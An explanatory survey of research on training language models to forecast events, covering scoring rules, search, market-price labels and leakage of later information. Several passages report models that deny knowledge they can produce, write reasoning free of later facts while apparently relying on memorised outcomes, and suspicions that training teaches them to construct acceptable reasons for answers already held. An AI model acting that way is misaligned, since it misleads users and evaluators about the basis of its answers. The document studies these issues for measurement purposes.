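In March 2026, Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, described a run with a much larger model in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?". Before training, other AI agents researched each question and added their findings to its prompt. The model described several scenarios for when the event might happen and gave each a weight, and software used these to calculate the probability that the event would happen before the deadline. Mantic sampled eight forecasts per question and used the Brier score as the reward, without the division.

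Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. The tournament uses a rescaled logarithmic score, on which always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. A score above 0 is easy to get, since always forecasting 18.8%, the rate of Yes answers in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models in the comparison. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the true outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%.

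When Mantic trained the same model without the stored research and the scenario tools, the model gained only about 3 points and never reached the full version's starting score. The research and tools therefore gave the model a better starting point and let it gain more from training. The trained model also made somewhat different errors from the other models. The best-scoring combination of five forecasts on the test questions used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

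Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so they covered the test period and the six months after it. The test questions were new to the model, but it may have learned about later events relevant to them, a weakness that Turtel and colleagues avoided.

The choice of scoring rule seems to matter less than the quality of the evidence, as long as the rule is proper. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scores as rewards for training gpt-oss-120b, with the same questions and other settings. The Brier reward gave a Brier score of 0.1648 and the logarithmic reward 0.1653, a difference too small to be meaningful. Calibration error fell from 0.110 in the untrained model to 0.057 with the Brier reward and 0.043 with the logarithmic reward. The worst of the five, a score that depends mostly on differences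 near 50%, reduced calibration error only to 0.095, and the model trained with it wrote responses about seven times as long as the shortest. The main comparison used one training run per score, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

In the same experiment, training halved the calibration error but only slightly improved the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't rose from 72.5% to 75.1%. Much of the overall improvement came from moving the probabilities, mostly downwards, on questions of which fewer than three in ten resolved Yes.

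Newer models still benefit from this kind of training, even with few questions. The table compares the runs that report ordinary Brier scores. Each row has its own test questions, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Run | Model | Training questions | Brier score before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 14B model | 110,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 12% |
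| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | 7,076 | 0.186 | 0.165 | 11% |
| Thinking Machines | Qwen3.8-27B | 1,024 | 0.200 | 0.171 | 15% |
| Thinking Machines | GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 26% |

The last two rows come from a test with only 256 questions, and the scores moved up and down during training. GLM-5.3, for instance, scored 0.175 after 16 steps, 0.194 after 48 and 0.159 after 64. Both models finished with their best score of the run, though.

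The gains do not always appear in live competition. The LessWrong post *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting* describes a bot built on a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's o4-mini that entered a small Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. The bot averaged fewer points than a simpler baseline on Yes/No questions (−0.7 against +2.4) but more on numerical ones (14.6 against 9.3). The sample was small and the bot also used several cooperating agents, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the training alone.

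### Training the search as well

In the runs so far, the model was given evidence that someone else chose. If the prompt lacks a decisive fact, training on that prompt can't supply it. The post *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, whose author worked on the subject for an Oxford thesis, reports that training on prepared summaries always reached a plateau, at a level that depended on the length of the summaries. The author then gave the model search tools restricted to old versions of the web, and performance kept rising.

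When the model does its own searching, the searches are part of the response, so the outcome rewards or penalises them along with the probability. Ye and colleagues show how this divides the model's error into two parts. Let q be the probability that all the evidence available on the forecast date would support, h the probability supported by what the model actually found, and r the probability it reports. Under the Brier score for a Yes/No question, the expected loss above the unavoidable minimum is the average of

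(q − h)² + (h − r)².

The first term is the error from missing evidence, and the second is the error from misreporting what the evidence supports. Training on a fixed prompt can reduce only the second, while training the model's search for evidence can reduce both. But the reward is a single number, so the model can't learn from it which error lowered the score.

*AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model could search a dated news archive, read articles and run calculations. It forecast most events on several dates, each time with only the news published by then, and every forecast was scored against the eventual outcome. On questions from March to May 2026, after the training period, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These are multi-option Brier scores, which run higher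 than those for Yes/No questions. Giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771 and 0.680.

To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues had the trained and untrained models forecast from each other's evidence. Training had improved both the evidence and the model's use of it. Training on forecasts from several dates per event also worked better than training on one date, even though all forecasts of an event share one outcome.

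*Do Your Own Research* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, on 2,113 Polymarket questions with up to three web searches for each. The calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 test questions, the trained model's Brier score was 0.254, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other commercial models. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, better than any of them, and the market scored 0.189. The questions were hard by design, since the project kept only those the market priced between 10% and 90%.

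It is also unclear whether learning to search produced the improvement, because training reduced the calibration error by even more in a variant without search, from 0.170 to 0.103. In the version with search, the number of attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, which the researchers interpret as greater discipline with evidence. But the limit was three searches, so part of the fall may be that the model stopped trying to exceed it. Training also increased the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast, from 79% to nearly 100%.

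*FutureWorld* combines search with live training. Each day it selected 500 questions from about 2,000 candidates and had three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, make four forecasts for each question. On average, the system could not find the answers to 36% of the questions by the next evening, when it computed the rewards. If that rate held, eight days of training gave each model about 2,600 usable questions. The researchers tested each day's saved version of the models on the same 500 questions, and the Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day.

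The forecasts were made only one day ahead, so the result may not apply to forecasts made months ahead. The models could also look up prediction markets during their searches, so they may have partly learned where to find the market's probability and how much weight to give it.

### Outcomes or crowd probabilities as labels

Some researchers use the crowd's probability as the training label instead of the outcome, mainly because it is less noisy. If the right probability is 60%, an outcome label of 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.24. A market price of 65% is off by five points, so its squared error is only 0.0025. The average of *n* outcomes from comparable, unrelated questions has a variance of 0.24/*n*, so it takes about 96 outcomes to give as good an estimate as that one price. With more outcomes than that, their average is the better estimate because it keeps getting closer to 60%,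 whereas averaging more prices from a crowd that is always five points too high doesn't remove the error.

Prices are also available before the event, so a developer can train on open questions without waiting for them to resolve and without any risk that the model has memorised the answer.

Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), tested the effect of noisy labels using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained one version of a small model on the correct answers. For a second version, Levy randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100, so an answer of 70 had a 70% chance of becoming 100. This imitates forecasting, where we see what happened but not how likely it was. After 512 examples, the first version answered correctly about 75% of the time and the second about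 65%. A third version, rewarded only for the format of its answers, was correct about 67.5% of the time, slightly more often than the version trained on noisy labels.

Levy then trained models on real forecasting questions. The models trained on outcomes, which had access to old versions of Wikipedia, ended up answering 50% to every question. Training on the prices of the 512 highest-volume Polymarket markets worked much better. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, with an average logarithmic loss of 0.42 compared with 0.62.

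Levy scored the price-trained models against prices, so this comparison shows that they learned to predict the market. It doesn't show that they became better at predicting events, or that prices are better labels. The experiments with outcomes also used standard GRPO, including the division by the spread. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets this and says that it weakens the outcome-based results. The division probably doesn't fully explain those results, since it tends to push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, not towards 50%. But models later trained on thousands of questions without the division did learn from outcomes, so the noise isn't a fundamental obstacle, though it is a reason to collect more questions.

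Training on prices also limits what a model can learn. The model maximizes its reward by predicting the crowd's price. It can average out the random errors of individual markets, but it will copy any error the crowd makes consistently. For this reason, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it is difficult for a model trained only on market predictions to surpass them, and recommends using prices together with outcomes.

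This limit may not matter much yet for a small model. In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 test, Polymarket had a Brier score of 0.151 and their best model had a worse score of 0.190, so a model that had learned to match the market would have forecast much better. The limit matters more for systems that already forecast about as well as the crowd. Even so, on questions priced near 50%, the 14B model's forecasts contained some information that market prices lacked, and training on price labels would have penalised it for departing from those prices.

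The Oxford author who wrote about search tools found a second drawback to training on prices from busy markets. The model improved quickly on similar questions, but the improvement carried over poorly to others. The author guesses that such questions attract a lot of online commentary, so the model learns to look for someone else's forecast instead of working one out. The author has since switched to training on outcomes.

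Another objection, unrelated to accuracy, is that a model trained on prices learns how confident other people are. A price is an opinion, though usually a well-informed one, rather than an outcome.

Combining the two labels requires some care. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* describes an earlier scheme that counts a forecast as correct if it lies within 15 points of the market price, on the side of the actual outcome. If the price is 60%, any forecast from 60% to 75% is correct when the event happens, and presumably any forecast from 45% to 60% is correct when it doesn't. A forecast of exactly 60% is correct either way, so using this scheme as a reward would favour copying the market. A weighted average of two Brier scores, one against the price and one against the outcome, is more predictable. If the weights are equal, the market price is 60%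 and the right probability is 70%, the best forecast to report is 65%. This leaves half of the crowd's error but reduces the variance of the label to a quarter of what it would be with the outcome alone.

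## Could the model already know the answer?

The model could already know the answer if the event took place before its training data actually ended. Training on outcomes assumes that the model cannot remember the result and so has to weigh evidence. The usual safeguard is to use only questions that resolved after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. But that date is less reliable than it looks, and if the model has seen later information, researchers cannot tell from scores alone how much difference it made.

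### Why a stated cutoff is not a guarantee

Developers publish a cutoff to warn users that a model's answers about later events may be unreliable, not to help researchers choose forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that the date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further on newer material, such as users' choices between two answers, and some of it can mention events after the cutoff.

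A model on a company's website can also get facts from after its training cutoff through its system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation. When Claude's stated cutoff was November 2024, its system prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

Some developers publish no training cutoff, and asking the model for it is unreliable. Alibaba gave none for the Qwen3 models that Chandak and colleagues trained in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. When they asked the models, the most common answers were October 2023 and June 2024. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, put the cutoff of another Qwen3 model at about March 2025. These estimates for one family of models differ by up to 17 months.

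A model may also deny knowing something that it can produce. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, as OpenAI's documentation did, and answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November, which was not announced until 8 November. The model may have guessed the day, since newspapers had already discussed a November visit in October, so this isn't proof that it was trained on later data. But it shows that a model's denial is weak evidence of ignorance.

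A model cannot already know an answer that became public after its release, provided its weights have not changed since then and nobody has added later facts through the system prompt. The question's closing date is not a reliable substitute for the date the answer became public, because an election question, for example, can close weeks after everyone knows who won. Paleka and colleagues think a margin of a few months after the stated training cutoff would probably be enough in practice, but new models now come out so soon after their cutoffs that this margin often reaches the release date anyway.

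Chandak and colleagues used this bound for their test. Alibaba released the Qwen3 weights in April 2025, and the test questions resolved between May and August. The bound does not protect their training questions, which resolved between January 2024 and April 2025. Chandak and colleagues consider this acceptable because the models usually treat events of 2024 as future events. GPT-4o also treated November 2023 as the future until someone changed its system prompt.

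### The newest models have the fewest questions

A strict rule about dates excludes many questions. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 120 questions about past events, drawn from a set that mostly resolved between December 2025 and February 2026. For each model, they removed the questions that had opened before its cutoff. The table shows results for four of the models answering without search.

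| Model | Stated cutoff | Usable questions | Accuracy on all 120 | Accuracy on usable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 118 | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 108 | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 68 | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 55 | 69.2% | 52.7% |

Without the removed questions, GPT-5.4 went from the most accurate of the four models to the least. Chi and colleagues attribute the fall to memorised facts, but the evidence for this is mixed. They chose which questions to remove by opening date, and most of the questions resolved months after GPT-5.4's cutoff, so its training data probably did not include the outcomes of many removed questions. Those questions may instead have been easier. The more secure result is that the number of usable questions falls by more than half from the oldest cutoff to the newest.

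Paleka and colleagues expect the shortage to get worse, because developers release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. The remaining questions also cover only short periods. If a developer released a model in June and trains it in September, safe questions can only ask about events up to three months after the release. An older model has more usable questions but is usually a worse forecaster. If developers start updating their models continuously, there may be no safe past events left.

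### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

One way around the shortage would be to use older events and tell the model to ignore everything after a chosen date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models and about 470 Yes/No questions from Metaculus tournaments. They classified about 200 questions as resolving before all the models' cutoffs and about 275 as resolving after. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If this instruction worked, the models should do about equally well on both groups.

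Without the instruction, the models had much better Brier scores on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, with 91% closed on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes events such as elections harder for a model to set aside.

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering made little further difference, even though more than 98% of the reasoning passed a check for facts from after the chosen date. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o do the checking, and human readers agreed with 94% of a sample of 36 of its judgments. The three models that their developers had trained specifically to reason passed slightly more often than the other six (98.8% against 98.2%), but their remaining gap was larger (0.097 against 0.067).

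For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the probability that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It wrote that such ceasefires are historically rare, gave a rough starting figure of 10–20%, and answered 4%. This reasoning shows no knowledge of 2023, but a model that had memorized the outcome could have written the same words. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning teaches models to construct acceptable reasons for answers they already have. This is a guess, since the study only compared models that were already trained.

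The gap could also mean that the later questions were harder. Human forecasters did only slightly worse on them, with a Brier score of 0.243 compared with 0.232 on the earlier ones. But this doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because the humans forecast in the first two weeks after each question opened, while the models were told to forecast as if it were still the start of 2023. Even a model that followed this instruction perfectly should predict 2025 less accurately than 2023, because 2025 is further away.

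Comparing models on identical questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136, better than GPT-5.1's 0.204. GPT-5.1's cutoff was September 2024. DeepSeek's was later, though Li and colleagues give it once as December 2024 and once as January 2025. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek did slightly worse, with 0.23 against 0.21, so better forecasting alone does not explain its lead on the late-2024 questions.

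### Why being up to date looks like leakage

People usually check a backtest for leakage by comparing scores before and after the model's cutoff, and suspect leakage if the earlier scores are better. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied this kind of check to questions whose outcomes could not have been in the models' training data. For each of five leading models, it took ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff and compared the earlier half with the later half. To allow for difficulty, it measured how far each forecast improved on the crowd's Brier score. Four of the five models still failed the check, with gaps of up to 0.061 in favour of the earlier questions.

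This result holds only if the stated cutoffs cover all training data. In support, Zhang and Stadie report that the gaps all collapsed when they compared the five models over the same calendar period.

The likely cause is recency. A model has more information about the world just before its cutoff than about the world a year later, and any forecaster could legitimately use that information. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 2025 and told to ignore everything after 2022. Its reasoning still cited a report from 25 November 2024 that a deal was close, and it answered 45%. The model apparently didn't recall that the ceasefire did happen, but it had much more information than a model whose training data ended that summer. This advantage fades for events further from the cutoff, so scores get worse over time without any leakage.

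Adding more questions cannot separate the effect of remembered outcomes from the effect of knowing the earlier period better. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. Without remembering any outcomes, it might still have scored 0.15 on the earlier questions because it knew that period better, or it might have scored 0.20, in which case memory accounts for the other 0.05. A larger sample would make the 0.15 more precise, but both explanations would still fit. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a backtest is free of leakage, because the earlier questions may have been harder for the model and leakage may have offset the difference.

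Zhang and Stadie therefore use information from outside the backtest. If the training cutoff is known accurately, they look for a sudden jump in the loss at that date. The advantage of having recent information fades gradually, but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a jump is a sign of leakage. The method measures leakage only near the cutoff. It can also miss some leakage, for example when an outcome was effectively public before its official date or when reports of an event were slow to enter the training data.

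Alternatively, they compare the model with a clean control, a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge fades in a similar way. The estimate of leakage is

(target's loss after − target's loss before) − (control's loss after − control's loss before).

Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this, with DeepSeek as the target and GPT-5.1 as the control. DeepSeek's loss rises by 0.094 from the late-2024 questions to the clean ones (0.136 to 0.23), while GPT-5.1's rises by 0.006 (0.204 to 0.21). The difference of 0.088 would be a large amount of leakage. But GPT-5.1 is not a well-matched control, because its training data ended earlier and it had less background for late 2024, so some of the difference may reflect recency rather than leakage. Zhang and Stadie show that a poor control can create the appearance of leakage. They found no significant leakage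 when they tested a Qwen3.5 model against GPT-5, chosen for its similar pattern of knowledge. With the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control, the estimate rose to 0.055.

Li and colleagues also found that each model's loss rose sharply around its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. The rises came at different dates, so they cannot be explained by a period when questions were harder for every model. Quarterly averages are too coarse to show whether performance dropped suddenly or declined steeply. The models were told to ignore later knowledge, including both remembered outcomes and recent background, so the instruction clearly failed whichever they used. But the remaining 52% should not be read as the share of the gap due to memorised answers.

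### How much a partial memory is worth

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe the effect with a weight w between 0 and 1, which is how far later information moves the forecast from its honest value towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

The distance between forecast and outcome shrinks to 1 − w of what it was. Since the Brier score squares this distance, the score shrinks to (1 − w)² of its honest value, and the saving is

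honest Brier score × w(2 − w).

Suppose the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score falls by 75%, to 0.09. Moving it only 30% of the way, to 58%, still cuts the score by 51%.

The formula also implies that leakage matters most for surprising outcomes. If the honest forecast had been 90%, even a perfect memory would have improved the score by only 0.01. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports a similar pattern across three tasks. When the researchers made a model correct its own answers for later knowledge, its performance dropped by only 0.002 on court cases, but by 0.080 on basketball salaries and 0.102 on stock rankings. The tasks use different scores, so the sizes of the drops are not strictly comparable, but their order fits the idea that models rely most on later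 knowledge when earlier evidence helps least.

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately adding leakage to training data. They continued training two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), except that they removed the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions from one copy's data. The outcomes appeared in news-style documents about the questions, and each question had between 0 and 64 documents.

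The two copies did equally well on questions with no documents about them. For the copy that saw outcomes, one document about a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The improvement on the hardest fifth was smaller than the formula predicted because the model absorbed less of the leaked information about those questions.

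The copy that never saw an outcome also improved on the original model's Brier score, by 0.036 on the same topics, just from reading about the background. In this experiment, recent background information helped nearly as much as sixteen documents that stated the answer.

The planted leakage also shows that the jump at the cutoff can overstate how much a model benefits from leakage. The true benefit averaged 0.024 per question, but the jump was 0.052. The documents had mostly reported that events did not happen, which shifted the model's forecasts towards No. This bias hurt its forecasts more on later questions, which inflated the jump.

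When Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to commercial models, they found one clear sign of leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, compared with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes existed. The estimate depends on only 60 questions on one side of that date and 339 on the other. Other comparisons found no significant leakage, but many of them could not have reliably detected leakage smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. Leakage too small for these tests to detect can therefore be larger than the gains researchers hope to measure, since training improved the Brier score of Turtel and colleagues' 14B model by only 0.025.

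### What leaked questions teach

In a test, leakage makes a model look better than it is. In training, the score becomes the reward, so leakage can also change how the model behaves.

Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether any new country would join NATO in 2023 and told it to ignore later knowledge. The model answered 100%, writing that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the accession. Finland did join that year, so under a reward of 1 minus the Brier score, this answer would receive 1.00. A response that used only what people knew in January 2023 and said 80% would receive 0.96. Training would therefore make the response that recalled the ratifications more likely.

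When the answer hasn't leaked, careful reasoning can get a much lower reward. The same model forecast whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. It estimated that about one country signed per month, calculated a 63% chance of at least one signature, and answered 67%. No country signed, so the reward would be 0.55.

A proper score does not correct this problem. If the model remembers that an event happened, its best report is 100%. But the developer wants it to learn how confident to be given the evidence in the prompt. If that evidence supports 70% and the model's memory raises its forecast to nearly 100%, the reward trains it to be nearly certain on evidence that does not justify it. On an open question, the model might become cautious again because it has no answer to remember, or it might keep the confidence it has learned. None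 of these studies used an outcome reward to train one model on leaked questions and another on clean ones, so the harm is an inference from how the reward works and from tests of finished models. The closest training result is that Chandak and colleagues' model became worse at forecasting when it was trained on questions whose wording gave away the answer.

Leakage can also distort the measured benefit of training. A trained model and its original version start with the same knowledge, so a leaked test question doesn't automatically favour either. But if training teaches the model to make more use of what it already knows, its higher score on leaked questions will look like better forecasting.

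*TEMPO* tries to train models not to use information from after a question's cutoff date. The model must list its evidence with dates, explain its reasoning and make a prediction, and a program counts the claims from after the cutoff. Accuracy affects the reward only if no response in a group contains such a late claim. Otherwise, each response in the group is rewarded only for avoiding them, earning 1 with no late claims, 0.61 with one and 0.37 with two. In tests on stocks, salaries and court cases, the rate of late claims fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

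This is a measured effect of training, but it concerns what the model writes. Zhang and Stadie chose past events whose outcomes the models could have seen. Even when the written evidence contains no later information, the reward for accuracy still favours recalling the right answer and supporting it with older facts. Li and colleagues found that a forecast can benefit from later knowledge even when the written reasoning contains none. Accuracy also rose by 6–13% on tasks with good early evidence. The models may have learned to use that evidence better, but the gain doesn't establish this because they may have remembered the outcomes.

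### Learning the future during training

Even if a model starts with no knowledge of the outcomes, it can learn about them during training. Each update changes the weights according to what happened, and the outcome of one event is often evidence about another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and then has to predict who will win the primaries. The election winner must have won a primary first, so the second question is much easier.

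Putting the questions in date order prevents this example, but it does not recreate the original task. The model has learned something about the events of September by the time it reaches the October questions. Paleka and colleagues argue that it therefore practises forecasting over shorter periods than the dates suggest. Overlapping questions are also a problem. Suppose one question resolves on 1 June, and another asks the model to forecast from 1 May what will happen by 1 July. If the questions are ordered by resolution date, the model learns the June outcome before it makes the second forecast, although nobody could have known that outcome on 1 May.

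Training on the same questions more than once creates a more direct risk, because after the first pass the model may already have learned which answer earned the reward. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once. They report, without giving figures, that repeated passes lead to severe overfitting, meaning that the model learns the training answers instead of a skill that works on new questions.

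Chandak and colleagues, by contrast, trained a model for five passes over about 52,000 free-form questions and 2,000 Yes/No questions, and it still improved on events from after the training period. They also found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order, but again gave no figures. For the final run, they shuffled the questions within each type.

The two reports do not directly contradict each other. Chandak and colleagues do not compare five passes with one, so a single pass might have worked even better. They do compare orders, and shuffling did not noticeably harm forecasts of later events, but this doesn't show what the model learned about the training events themselves.

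The type of question may also matter. On a Yes/No question, a single reward reveals the outcome, because a forecast of 80% earns 0.96 if the answer is Yes and 0.36 if it is No. On a question that asks for a name, the reward reveals the right name only if the model has guessed it. Otherwise the model learns only that its guesses were wrong. Turtel and colleagues used only Yes/No questions, so their model could have memorised outcomes more easily. Neither group tested this explanation.

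Levy's training on market prices provides a little more evidence. Levy used a single pass and did not separate the training and validation questions by date. In the note added to the second version of the thesis, Levy also regrets this, but reports that it did not affect the results in practice.

Turtel and colleagues tested their model on events later than those in its training questions, as did Chandak and colleagues, so memorising the training questions would not have given either model the test answers. Mantic's run lacked this protection.

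## Does the search tool give the answer away?

A search tool can give the answer away even if the model's training data ended long before the event, and an ordinary search engine with a date filter often does. Models still need search to forecast, because their knowledge stops at their training cutoff. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast each of 230 Polymarket events on several dates. When the models could search the news up to each date, their average multi-option Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, but it stayed flat when they couldn't search.

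Most researchers rely on the search engine's date filter to keep later evidence out of a backtest. For a forecast dated 11 November 2021, a program adds a condition such as "before:2021-11-11" to each query, and the engine returns only pages that it dates before that day. However, the model then reads each page as it stands today, including any edits made since then.

### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

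*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 queries, and each engine returned about 100 pages that it dated before the question opened. The searches returned 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions. The model gpt-oss-120b graded every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

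| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with a page that strongly hints at or reveals the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with a page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The problem was worse for older questions, whose pages had more time to change. For cutoffs in 2021 or 2022, about 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 27% for cutoffs in 2025.

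El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts using 93 Yes/No questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. They gave gpt-oss-120b different groups of pages and compared its Brier scores.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages that strongly hint at or reveal the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
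| Only pages that reveal the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

On these questions, nearly all the apparent benefit of search came from leaks. Search can also help without leaks, since dated news improved the scores of all 12 models in Forecast-Dojo.

The difference between 0.242 and 0.108 probably overstates how much leaks affect a typical backtest. The researchers chose questions whose answers had leaked and gave the model the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally appear alongside them.

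The same model served as both judge and forecaster, and as judge it had access to the outcome. It could have misclassified a legitimate article that correctly predicted the outcome as a leak. The same article would probably also shift its forecast towards the correct answer, improving its score although nothing had leaked. El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge that the model may make the same errors in both roles. As a check, two people graded 134 of the pages. The model's grades matched theirs in 76% of cases, counting grades 0 and 1 as one, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

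### How later information gets past the filter

The simplest way for a search tool to give the answer away is to return a page that its owner keeps updating. One Metaculus question, opened in November 2021, was about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a database of missile launches that a research centre had first published in 2017 and had since updated to include launches through 2023.

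An article can also stay the same while the page around it changes. For the missile question, the search returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

Some pages carry wrong dates. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023. A program that checks the date printed on the page would not have excluded it.

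Search results sometimes give the answer away by omission. One question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that included no such war, so a reader could infer that the answer was No.

Past figures can change too. Paleka and colleagues cite Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer show the original numbers, so a model that searches for the 2000 earnings may get a figure that nobody had in 2000.

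A subtler leak comes from the ranking of results. Google ranks even pages from 2018 with its current algorithm, which can reflect what became important later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only during the pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article about the US Electoral College, a year before the events of 6 January 2021 made that connection obvious. These examples don't prove that the algorithm was responsible, but if it was, filtering pages by their content can't solve the problem, because every page may really be old. Ranking by simple word matching or with a model from before the forecast date would avoid this leak, but either may return less useful results.

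### Copying the crowd

Search can also find other people's forecasts of the same event. On Manifold, for example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they explained their reasons. Using a crowd forecast made before the model's forecast date isn't temporal leakage, because anyone could have read it then. But a model that copies the crowd will score about as well as the crowd without weighing any evidence, so it would be circular to conclude from its score that it matches human forecasters.

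Copying the crowd's forecast or the market price works very well. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reproduces the ForecastBench ranking from April 2026, in which Gemini 3 Pro, which could not search but had the crowd's forecast in its prompt, tied for third place with Grok 4.20, which could search. Murphy also tested a baseline with no language model that repeated the market price on market questions. On 200 such questions, it had a Brier score of about 0.034. Murphy's own agent, which saw the price and could also search, scored about 0.026, but the difference was not statistically significant.

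Researchers have to keep crowd forecasts away from a model to measure its own judgment. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) blocked 14 prediction-market sites. The best models it tested still did about as well as Polymarket, though on only 54 questions. In Forecast-Dojo, which also withholds prices, all 12 models did worse than the market. The best model's multi-option Brier score was 0.546, against the market's 0.498. Blocking market sites also stops a model from opening a market's current page, which would show the outcome as well as the odds. It doesn't remove odds that journalists quote in articles.

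Paleka and colleagues suggest instead giving the model the crowd's forecast during tests and measuring how much the model improves on it. Rewarding this improvement in GRPO would not discourage copying. The crowd's score is the same for all of a model's answers to one question, so subtracting it leaves the answers' advantages unchanged.

### Defences and their costs

Researchers have tried several ways to keep later information out, and most combine more than one.

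| Defence | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen news archive | Later edits, if the archive relies on publishers' dates | Misses sources outside the news |
| Gap before the resolution date | Pages that someone updated long afterwards | Loses the last days of evidence |
| Layered filters on live search | Leaks the filters miss, and the effects of ranking | Discards honest pages |
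| Claim-by-claim checking | Influences that the written explanation leaves out | Extra rounds of search and checking |
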